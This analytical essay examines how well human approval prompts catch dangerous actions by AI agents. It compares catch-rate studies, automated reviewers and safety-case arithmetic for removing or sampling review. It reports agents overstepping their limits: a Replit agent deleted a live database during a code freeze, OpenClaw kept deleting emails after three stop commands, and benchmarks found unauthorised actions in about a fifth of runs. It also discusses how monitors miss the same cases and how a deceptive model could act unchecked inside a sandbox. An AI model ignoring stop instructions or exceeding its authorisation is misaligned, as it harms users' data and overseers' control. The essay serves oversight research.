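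Until then the change had mainly concerned programmers, but Claude apps also serve people who have never used a command line. Anthropic says that the data in its announcement is specific to Claude Code, but that it used the findings to strengthen auto mode across its products. A study of dangerous commands can't establish how well a person or an automated check would judge an email to a client or the deletion of a calendar.

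Users may still get confirmation requests under such a default. In Claude Code, the agent may ask the user for approval after the automated check blocks an action, and manual approvals return after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Users might read a few requests about suspicious actions more carefully than hundreds about routine ones. But when the check wrongly passes a harmful action, the user gets no request, so the first factor in the calculation is zero and their attentiveness makes no difference.

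OpenAI took a similar step in July 2026 with ChatGPT Work, an agent for long office tasks. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*, OpenAI's most advanced models check important actions before they run.

On September 29, OpenAI introduced dots, which *Introducing dots* describes as "always-on agents built to handle everything". According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, each dot has its own cloud computer and keeps working between conversations. The user gives it a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it may do on its own, and it can bring results back for review. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* adds that the user can pause it at any time.

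Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that OpenAI's dots ask users for approval before sensitive actions. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists custom rules, which let users set their preferences, and a separate check before dots act. The company says there that it helps keep "important decisions in your hands".

*Your Agent's Approve Button Is Training Users to Stop Reading* (2026), an article by the product-design firm AI Guild Blue, reports that users were advised to "always review consequential work" and that a few tasks, such as changing a password, stay with the user. The advice is sound for a slide deck, which does no harm until somebody presents it, but review comes too late for an email that the dot has already sent. Watch mode can't solve this problem, because a dot does much of its work while the user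 is away.

Logins show how much more one approval now covers. With Operator, the user typed each password herself. Ortiz's *Dots opens up* (2026) reports that since December 2, 2026, dots can sign in with logins saved in ChatGPT's own password manager or in 1Password. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) explains that the user checks the address and approves the login, and the dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. With 1Password, the model doesn't see the password.

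This protects the password well, but the user approves access before she knows what the dot will do with it. If the dot misfiles a document on that site two days later, her approval of the login did nothing to prevent it. Further protection depends on the dot asking again or on the automated check. According to Xcelcor, OpenAI says its defences against hidden instructions on web pages reduce the risk without removing it.

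Purchases may also stop requiring individual approval. ChatGPT Wallet, which launched in November for US Pro subscribers and reached US Plus users on December 2, still requires approval of each purchase. But Steele reports that OpenAI told users at the launch that it expects them eventually "to delegate purchases entirely to their agent" within limits on spending, category or time. The user would then approve a rule in advance, without seeing the individual orders. A $200 limit on each order would cap the loss from any one mistake even if nobody was paying attention, which a confirmation request can't do, but it would also let through every wrong order under $200.

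## How often do people catch a dangerous action?

The 13.6% catch rate comes from an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, in the article announcing Claude Code's new default. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, and they answered approval prompts while working in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

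Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (about 14%) refused the command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Testers refused it about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after they had answered 50 or more prompts.

The decline is less certain than the overall figure. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people and don't show how the same person's performance changed with fatigue. Testers who click fastest may also get through the most prompts, which would explain part of the decline. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to make the swap.

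The company also ran the same commands through Claude Code's automated reviewer, which blocked 937 of them (89%). People stopped only six of the 116 commands that the software let through (about 5%), so in this experiment a person checking after the software would have added very little.

### Does the figure carry over to real work?

Some features of the experiment probably made people seem worse at catching dangerous actions than they are. The testers weren't working on their own code, and they could reasonably assume that a test environment held nothing worth protecting. They therefore had less reason to refuse a destructive command than a developer whose own database is at risk.

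Other features should have made the task easier. The commands were clearly dangerous, whereas a harmful command in real work can look routine. The swapped text probably didn't fit the work around it, so it should have stood out. People also tend to be more careful when they know someone is evaluating them.

Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it was justifying a change that removed most prompts. It chose the commands and doesn't list them. It also doesn't say how many harmless commands the testers refused, so nobody can tell whether the 143 recognised the danger or were just more inclined to refuse. Still, if people caught nine in ten dangerous commands, these choices would be unlikely to bring the figure down to 13.6%. The true rate for developers on their own projects could plausibly be two or three times higher, but that would still be a poor basis for a safety argument.

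Despite this result, Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. In its earlier engineering article, Anthropic conceded that automatic approval is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. The experiment measured what people do when nobody has told them to be careful, which is the usual situation for a Claude Code user.

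### What approval rates leave out

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported earlier. Anthropic takes the newer figure as a sign that many users click through by reflex. That may well be true, but an approval rate can't establish it.

Suppose a user sees 1,000 prompts, of which five are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would refuse only those five, for an approval rate of 99.5%. A careless user who refused 30 prompts at random would have a lower approval rate, 97%, but would usually stop none of the dangerous five. To tell the two apart, someone has to know which prompts were dangerous, as was known in the experiment.

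*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that only 0.8% of agents' actions through Anthropic's public API appeared irreversible. A Claude model classified the actions, and an irreversible action isn't necessarily harmful, but the figure gives some idea of how rarely a careful user would need to refuse. So the rise from 93% to 97% could mean either that users had become less careful or that the agent was proposing fewer bad commands.

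The 39% rejection rate for plans doesn't show how often people catch dangerous actions either, because many of those rejections are matters of taste. Users' settings are better evidence. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts switched off, and Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some time either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. By June 2026, 5% of active command-line users had a rule allowing any shell command. Another 43% had rules allowing programs such as Python, which can do nearly anything a shell command can. Even attentive users with these settings will never see many of the commands that could hurt them.

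### Why other studies find higher catch rates

People did much better in a browser game, where they missed about a third of dangerous commands. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions. Players approved or denied a coding agent's commands under time pressure, and lost points for approving dangerous commands or denying safe ones.

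The game warned players to expect threats, and about 34% of the commands were threats. Its creator calls this a "big caveat", since such commands are rare in ordinary work. The game's results differ most clearly from Anthropic's in the easiest cases. Players missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that erases a whole disk, while Anthropic's testers missed 86.4% of commands that the company also describes as clearly dangerous.

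About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. Players blocked a harmless command that clears out old build files 45% of the time. A developer who refused that often would soon find the agent useless and might turn the prompts off.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people who don't work in software supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of those seven, on average.

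That average combines very different results for different actions. Participants approved an unrequested call to the airport 88.2% of the time, presumably because most of them thought it was a good idea, but approved an unrequested public post about the trip only 20.6% of the time. Excluding the airport call raises the share blocked to about 68%. Users don't always want to stop an out-of-scope action, so some of the apparent misses in Yan's study may have been sensible decisions.

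In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. The 20 volunteers who saw a conventional prompt stopped 45% of the unsafe requests.

| Study | Reviewers | Share of requests that were bad | Share of bad requests stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 13.6% |
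| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people outside software | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| scalex.dev | Players of an online game | About 34% | About 66% |

The studies used different people, tasks and kinds of harm, so the table can't isolate a cause. But the three higher catch rates all come from settings where at least a third of the requests were bad, and people who keep seeing bad requests have a reason to keep checking. At the plumbing firm, two payments in 400 are wrong. The owner knows her suppliers, which should help her, but the share of bad requests she sees is much closer to the testers' than to the players'. A safety case that used the game's catch rate would probably be far too optimistic.

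### What developers say, and what goes wrong

Surveys can reach people doing their own work, but they record only what people say about themselves. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, a figure Salerno and colleagues think is probably too low.

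About three quarters of people also said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said they look harder at anything unexpected. This is a reasonable way to handle hundreds of prompts and might well catch a command that erases a disk, but it works less well against a harmful command that looks like the harmless ones before it.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about seven types of agent action, from reading secret files to running destructive commands. They found that 64% often approve at least one type without close review. Developers who read the agent's code carefully did so about as often as the rest (61% against 67%, a difference that could be due to chance).

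Knowing about the danger didn't seem to help either. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear more stories and approve more commands. The survey can't show whether people heard of a problem before or after they started approving things without close review. Approving a familiar, low-risk action without much thought can also be sensible, so the 64% figure isn't a rate of mistakes.

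Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, including deletions, overwrites and leaked passwords. In 158 of the reports, somebody had suffered confirmed harm, and the others described possible attacks or weaknesses. Weak user review contributed to 105 of the 290.

In 80 of those 105 reports, the agent had automatic approval, so the user wasn't checking individual actions. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt didn't tell the user enough to judge the action. People rarely post online about a bad command they refused, so the collection contains almost no successful catches and can't be used to calculate a catch rate.

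### Why people miss dangerous actions

Human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, offers several explanations. One is that people get worse at spotting a rare event the longer they watch for it. Wu and colleagues also cite evidence that people monitor automation less closely when they are busy with something else. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that operators get less practice at catching an automated system's failures as those failures become rarer. Safety drivers in test cars have the same problem.

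Unlike a road or a radar screen, an approval prompt stops the work until the user answers. She can't overlook it entirely, but she can answer without reading it. Through habituation, people respond less and less to a signal that keeps arriving with no consequence. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that permissions had been a worry at first, but similar requests kept coming and "after that, I stopped caring".

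Automation bias can affect even a user who reads every word. The agent has usually been right, so when it proposes a command, she takes that as a reason to think the command is safe. In the same survey, 31.8% of respondents said they watch an agent less closely once it has proved reliable. A good record is a reason to trust an agent, but its record on ordinary tasks is weak evidence of what it will do after reading a malicious web page.

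Habituation within a session can't explain most of Anthropic's result. It might account for the fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5%, but even testers who saw the command early missed it about 83% of the time. Perhaps they were already habituated from their own work, or trusted the agent, or didn't care what happened in a test environment. The experiment can't separate these explanations, which need different remedies. Showing fewer prompts would help with habituation but do little for a user who trusts the agent too much.

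The remaining explanation is that a prompt usually shows the command rather than its effect, so even an attentive user can miss the danger. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks like a routine installation step but runs whatever code the file contains. To judge it, the user would have to read the file.

The command that players of the browser game missed most often was a disguised one, `npm run analyze`, which runs a script stored elsewhere in the project. Players approved it 64.7% of the time, although the agent's log, just above the prompt, showed that the script would send data to an outside address. scalex.dev found that players missed three such commands 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attacks that stole data or ran hostile code.

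Hossain and colleagues tested the explanation more directly. In one of their scenarios, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv, which it has built from the raw invoices. The recipient is allowed, the file name is unremarkable, and nothing in a conventional prompt would reveal where the data came from.

They gave separate groups of 20 volunteers different amounts of information:

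| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

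Volunteers who had more information approved fewer unsafe requests. The difference between the last two groups could be chance, so it is unclear whether arranging the facts around the consequence helps more than listing them. Even the best-informed volunteers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they took twice as long over each decision as those with the short description. Twelve decisions are also too few to show how users behave by the two-hundredth prompt, when they may no longer be willing to spend half a minute reading.

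### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Usage data give mixed evidence on whether repeated prompts make experienced users less careful. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* found that newer Claude Code users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with around 750 sessions behind them. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of the agent's work), compared with 5% for new users.

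Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users check each action beforehand and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder, by contrast, reported that experienced users give the agent more freedom "but don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the data, because the rate of interruption nearly doubled but even experienced users let more than nine in ten turns run without interruption.

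Their reasons for interrupting matter more for safety. The most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Stopping a dangerous action isn't among the five most common reasons Anthropic lists, although some corrections may have prevented harm. The pattern was similar in Wu and colleagues' survey, where 65% of developers said they step in when the agent has misunderstood the task, and 34% when it is about to run a risky or destructive command. Experienced users seem to watch the agent mostly to check that it is doing the job they wanted.

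## How much protection is lost when review is removed or made occasional?

The damage from dropping a human check depends on how much the check was preventing. Suppose an agent takes N actions, of which a share p are dangerous. A reviewer sees a share s of the dangerous ones and stops a share h of those she sees. The rest run:

expected number of dangerous actions that run = N × p × (1 − s × h)

Here h is the catch rate and s, the coverage, is the share of *dangerous* actions that reach the reviewer, which can differ a lot from the share of all actions that do. If a consumer agent decides for itself when to ask for review, s can't exceed the chance that it asks when an action is dangerous.

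Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous. If a person reviews every action and catches 95% of the dangerous ones, an average of 0.5 dangerous actions run. Without review, all 10 run, so removing it multiplies the harm by 20. If the reviewer catches only 13.6%, the rate Anthropic measured among its 1,053 testers, an average of 8.6 run with review, and removing it multiplies the harm by only 1.16.

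| Catch rate, with every action reviewed | Dangerous actions that run, out of 10 | Removing review multiplies harm by |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1 | 100 |
| 95% | 0.5 | 20 |
| 90% | 1.0 | 10 |
| 60% | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| 13.6% | 8.6 | 1.16 |

Safety engineers call the last column the risk reduction factor, and Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has benchmarks for it at chemical plants. HSE typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to act correctly one time in ten. It allows one in a hundred at best, and only where the company has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training and keeps checking that they work. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* requires a company that claims a factor above 10 for an alarm and the operator who answers it to treat them as a safety instrumented system, a category with its own engineering standard.

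A 95% catch rate is therefore an ambitious claim even for a trained operator who hears a distinctive alarm and follows a written procedure. A Claude Code user answering her sixtieth permission prompt of the day has no such alarm or procedure.

The factor of 1.16 is partly an argument for removing review, since a firm that drops such a weak check loses little. But if the firm's safety argument assumed that review caught 95% of dangerous actions, the argument was false even with the reviewer in place. It implied 0.5 dangerous actions when there were 8.6, about 17 times as many. Removing the reviewer might not reveal the error, since a rise from 8.6 incidents to 10 is small enough to pass for ordinary variation. Managers who saw no clear change could conclude that the agent had been safe all along, when it had been about equally unsafe with and without review.

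### Reviewing only some actions

If the reviewer reads a random tenth of the actions and still catches 95% of the dangerous ones she sees, an average of 9.05 of the 10 dangerous actions will run. She loses 90% of the protection that full review provides, but she saves time. The best-informed volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment took about 33 seconds per decision. At that pace, reviewing 10,000 actions would take 92 hours, while reviewing a random tenth would take about nine.

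A risk rule can do much better. If it sends 80% of the dangerous actions to the same reviewer, only 2.4 run. The more harmless actions the rule also selects, the more she has to read.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe OpenAI's programming agent, Codex. The agent works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands, and it needs permission for anything else. In their illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company, 720 needed permission. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for each of these. An automated reviewer examined them instead and denied seven.

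Suppose 8 of the 10 dangerous actions were among the 720. A person reviewing those 720 would see a dangerous action about once in 90 prompts instead of once in 1,000. At a 95% catch rate, she would stop 7.6 of the 10, compared with about one under random review, while reading fewer actions.

The 80% is only an assumption, and the seven denials can't confirm it because they don't include dangerous actions that the automated reviewer approved or never saw. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions. The sandbox still limits what such actions can do, so some protection can remain without review.

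A rule's coverage can also fall sharply when the agent's work changes. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested a set of 174 text patterns meant to recognise dangerous actions. The patterns missed about 6% of the actions that should have been blocked in two collections of test cases, but 52.9% in a third, which covered areas such as cloud accounts and databases that the patterns didn't target. The 6% makes the patterns look better than they are, because their developers had used those two collections to tune or patch them. Suppose a firm used such patterns to choose which actions to send to a reviewer, who catches 95% of the dangerous ones they see in either kind of work. Moving the agent to work the patterns didn't target would then raise the share of dangerous actions that run from about 11% to 55%.

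Random review can reveal this kind of failure because it also includes actions that the rule classifies as safe, but it needs a large sample. If 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous, a reviewer who reads a random 1,000 and catches 95% of the dangerous ones she sees still has a 37% chance of finding none, so a clean sample is weak evidence that the rest are safe.

### Finding out afterwards

A reviewer who reads the log after the actions have run can't prevent any of them, but she can stop later ones. If she has the same chance, s × h, of detecting each dangerous action, the first one she detects will be, on average, dangerous action number 1/(s × h).

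| What she reads | Catch rate 95% | Catch rate 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | 1.05 | 7.4 |
| A random tenth | 10.5 | 74 |

The plumbing firm's agent makes two wrong payments a month. If the owner checked every tenth payment on the bank statement, and caught 95% of the wrong ones she checked, she would still take a little over five months, on average, to find the first. By then the firm would have sent out about $44,000 by mistake, based on the average size of the two errors described earlier. About one time in seven, more than 20 wrong payments would go through before she found any.

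The same delay would be tolerable for misfiled emails. But if the first dangerous action is a transfer that empties the account, even perfect inspection would find it only after the money had gone.

The averages in the table also overstate the protection when the agent keeps making the same mistake. An owner who doesn't recognise a fraudster's account number in March will probably miss it again in April.

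Even after something looks wrong, people need time to respond. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company monitors its own training and test runs. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. That is fast for a process involving people, but an agent taking ten actions a minute would take 600 in that hour.

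In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) would let software act first and have people audit it later only where the organisation can reverse the action soon enough. An accountable person would set limits in advance on what the software may do this way, and any action outside them would need approval first or be prohibited.

Requiring approval only for irreversible actions might leave little to approve. In Anthropic's API data, 0.8% of actions were irreversible. At that rate, a person would have to read 80 of every 10,000 actions, which would take about 45 minutes at 33 seconds each. But nearly half of that traffic was software engineering, and Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer. An agent that mostly writes to customers and pays suppliers would have a far higher share of irreversible actions. Someone would also have to identify these actions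 before they run.

### When two checks miss the same things

A company might keep a person as a second check behind an automated reviewer and argue that a dangerous action has to get past both. If their misses were independent, the chance of both missing the action would be the product of their miss rates. Anthropic's experiment can be used to test for independence because people and software judged the same commands. The software blocked 800 commands that people approved, and the other numbers can be calculated from that figure and the totals.

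| | Software blocked | Software allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If people's misses had been independent of the software's, people would have stopped 13.6% of the 116 commands that the software allowed, or about 16, but they stopped six. Together, the two checks stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the software alone.

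The ten missing catches matter less here than the low catch rate, because the pair would have caught only 90.5% even if the two checks' misses had been independent. The overlap in their misses is also somewhat uncertain. A shortfall of this size would rarely happen by chance if all 1,053 cases were separate, but Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. A few commands that were hard for both checks could account for most of the 110 cases that both missed.

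Ghanem gives the general form, which goes back to research on why separately written programs fail together:

chance that both miss = (chance that one misses × chance that the other misses) + covariance

The covariance is positive when the cases that are hard for one check tend to be hard for the other. Ghanem applies the equation to an AI system that introduces a flaw and a check that fails to find it, but the equation also holds for two checks. In Anthropic's data, the product is 9.5% and the observed rate is 10.4%, so the covariance is 0.9 percentage points.

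Ghanem adds that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming her own view is no longer independent of it. Anthropic's testers apparently didn't see the software's verdict, so a user who sees that an automated check has passed a command may well miss more of the same cases than the testers did.

Overlap in what two checks miss matters more when both checks are good, because a safety case can then claim a very low joint miss rate. Yang measured this overlap on 560 agent actions that should have been blocked. Two AI judges each missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same action 1.1% of the time, but both missed the same 5.2%, nearly five times as many. Judges from different companies overlapped almost as much as judges from the same one. Pairing a judge with the text patterns worked better, with a joint miss rate of 1.3% against a predicted 1.4%. Yang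 cautions that the data don't establish independence and that no attacker was trying to get past both.

Yang also found a human-review premise in the scoring. One judge gave a "review" verdict, which passes the action to a person, on 47 of the 560 actions. Its miss rate is 1.4%, the best of the four judges, if those verdicts count as catches, and an ordinary 9.8% if they count as misses.

Yang had no data on what a human reviewer would do with the 47. The true miss rate would be about 1.8% if the reviewer stopped 95% of them, but 8.7% if the reviewer stopped only 13.6%. Nearly all of the judge's apparent advantage would therefore depend on an untested reviewer.

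### Harm, volume and attention

A firm should run the calculation separately for each kind of harm, because a simple count of dangerous actions gives an overwritten scratch file the same weight as a deleted customer database. A rule that sends 80% of dangerous actions to a reviewer is a poor one if the other 20% includes deleting the customer database.

Anthropic had a model grade the harm in real Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer (auto mode). Both groups had some form of review, so the figures don't show what happens without any. Auto mode was also optional at the time, and the people who chose it may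 have been doing different work.

Removing prompts can also increase N. Anthropic says that business customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes for merging. If an agent with no review took 25% more actions, the number of dangerous actions that run would rise from 8.6 to 12.5. Harm would then rise by 45%, compared with 16% without the extra actions. The firm would also get more work done, so the harm per finished task might still be acceptable.

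The longer an agent runs before anyone looks at its work, the more time an early mistake has to spread. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Human involvement was already less common on harder tasks in Anthropic's earlier API data, where 67% of actions on highly complex tasks had some, compared with 87% on the simplest.

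An average failure rate also doesn't show whether failures are spread out or clustered. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* notes that AI systems are more prone than human employees to fail in the same way at once. An average of 0.5 dangerous actions per 10,000 could mean one in every second batch of 10,000, or none in 99 batches and 50 in the hundredth, after one planted instruction misled many copies of the agent.

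The catch rate may also change with the amount of review. Suppose a risk rule sent 80% of dangerous actions to users and produced so few prompts that they kept stopping 17% of the dangerous actions they saw, as Anthropic's testers did early in a session. They would stop 80% × 17%, or 13.6%, of all dangerous actions, which equals the testers' average when every dangerous command reached them. Less review would then not reduce protection. But nobody has shown that cutting prompts keeps people at the higher rate, and users who know that a rule has already picked out the risky actions may worry even less about the ones it lets through.

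## Which safety claims fall without the check, and which survive?

A safety argument for an agent usually combines several claims, and removing human review weakens some of them far more than others. Claims about consent, scope and responsibility tend to need a reviewer, while those about access, spending limits and backups depend more on how the agent's environment is set up.

| Claim | If nobody reviews | If a person reviews a sample | What would make it hold |
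|---|---|---|---|
| The agent takes no irreversible action without consent | Falls | Falls, unless the sample includes every irreversible action | Software that holds each irreversible action until somebody approves it |
| The agent stays within its task | Becomes an error rate | Still an error rate, but the firm can estimate it | Narrow permissions, though these only partly restore it |
| Injected instructions can't do harm because the user confirms | Falls | Falls | Cutting off outsiders' text, private data or the power to act |
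| People find mistakes early | Holds only for obvious mistakes | Holds for mistakes that recur often | Regular checks against outside records |
| The user authorised the action and so answers for it | She authorised the task, not the action | True only of the actions she saw | Approval of the exact action, or of explicit limits |
| The agent can't touch certain data or systems | Survives | Survives | No other route or spare password within the agent's reach |
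| Losses can't exceed a set amount | Survives | Survives | A limit on the total, not only on each payment |
| The firm can restore deleted data | Survives | Survives | Backups the agent can't delete, and somebody who notices in time |

### Consent before irreversible actions

An approval prompt can make the consent claim true because the software holds the deletion or transfer until the user answers. Without the prompt, the claim depends on the agent choosing to ask.

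Anthropic gives an example adapted from its internal incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those whose names matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. An approval prompt would have shown them the command and given them a chance to say so. Without one, their only consent was the original request, which didn't make clear which branches to delete.

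Reviewing only a sample of actions can't support an absolute claim, such as that the agent takes no irreversible action without the user's consent. If she reviews one irreversible action in ten, the agent takes the other nine without her consent. A rule that selects irreversible actions for her review would preserve the claim only if it included them all, even after the agent's work changed.

Even with full review, the claim can be true and offer little protection, because a user who approves an action without reading it has still consented. A safety case therefore also needs the claim that the user would have refused a harmful action.

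In two widely reported incidents, nobody removed the check. It had only ever been an instruction to the agent.

The first incident happened in July 2025 to Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, who was building an app with an AI agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing was to change. According to Fortune (2025), the agent also had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. On the ninth day it deleted the live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and 1,196 company profiles by SaaStr's count. Lemkin's side had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters, and SaaStr says the platform could not enforce a true freeze.

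In February 2026 Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. According to her post, which Willison reproduced, she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it, "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox, for weeks according to *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026). Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier conversation to fit the amount of text the model can read at once. The shortened version left out her instruction, and the agent started deleting emails.

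Live monitoring didn't help much either. Yue noticed, asked what the agent was doing, and told it three times in the next three minutes to stop, but it kept running deletion commands. She couldn't halt it from her phone and had to run to the computer. Goldman reports that the agent deleted her entire inbox, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete emails.

Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue as saying that she had already removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find. Better-worded instructions might have made the deletion less likely, but the software could still have dropped them. The test inbox gave no evidence about what would happen when the conversation grew too long.

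Both claims would have held if the program that carries out the agent's commands had blocked all deletions without approval. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides that uses the Replit deletion as a case, contrasts "a freeze expressed as words the model could ignore" with a check in code that rejects the request. According to the slides, no person saw the exact database change before it ran. Software that enforces the pause doesn't depend on the model remembering an instruction, but a person still has to read what the software shows them.

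### Staying within the task

Without human review, the claim that "the agent stays within its task" depends on the agent's own judgment, and researchers have begun to measure how often that judgment fails.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and UNC-Chapel Hill, uses 286 tasks developed from 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions. Each task specifies an instruction, what counts as completing it, and one or more actions the user hasn't authorised. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult an online forum. The agent finds the right fix but also posts the user's sensitive code in a reply on the forum.

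The test environment didn't block the unauthorised actions, but the agent could always finish the task without them. A separate AI model played the user. This simulated user didn't watch the agent, replied only when the agent contacted it, and had instructions to refuse any unauthorised action the agent proposed. The study therefore tested agents without pre-execution review.

Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the model, its settings and the software around it. Longer reasoning barely changed the average. Of the runs that completed the task, 19.1% also included an unauthorised action, which a user who looked only at the finished work could easily have missed.

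Zhang and colleagues found no clear evidence that agents are more careful when overstepping would do damage. They tested 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the unauthorised action caused direct harm, such as a privacy breach or a financial loss. The rates of unauthorised action were 17.9% with harm and 20.8% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

The 19.2% figure doesn't predict the rate in ordinary use. Each task contained some pressure to overstep, such as a vague instruction, a tempting shortcut or a malicious message, and most everyday tasks probably contain less. But the study counted only the unauthorised actions listed for each task, so it missed any others. Its tasks also lasted only about five minutes. A second benchmark, *SNARE* (2026), found unauthorised actions in 19.51% of ordinary coding tasks. The near match is probably a coincidence, since its scenarios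 were also designed to draw out this behaviour.

Confirmation requests seem to help, but only modestly. Agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that didn't. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, the surrounding software, the reasoning setting and the type of task. Asking may not be the cause, however, because agents may ask more often in tasks where the limits of their authority are easier to see.

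The 14.0% is discouraging because the simulated user was far more reliable than a real one. In 214 of the 313 runs (68.4%) where an agent overstepped and also consulted the user, it asked only after its first unauthorised action.

Stating the limits of a task may be worth doing, but it does not replace review, because the statement covers only what the user thought to write down and, as Lemkin's experience shows, an agent can ignore it. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) found that Claude Code took no out-of-scope actions in a set of scenarios whose instructions stated what the user had authorised. When they removed that statement, the rate rose to 17.1%. They interpret this as the agent matching the text of the statement instead of working out the boundary from the task.

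Evidence on software that makes the agent pause is mixed. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that permissive products such as Claude Code took substantially more unrequested actions than OpenHands, which asks before continuing. The gap almost disappeared in Zhang and colleagues' study, with 18.1% for OpenHands and between 19% and 20% for the other two systems. This may be because their environment let every agent ask but didn't require them to.

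Narrow permissions can restore part of the claim. An agent without permission to post on the forum can't post the user's code there. But permissions usually allow more than the user intends. An assistant allowed to delete files to tidy a folder can also delete the wrong ones.

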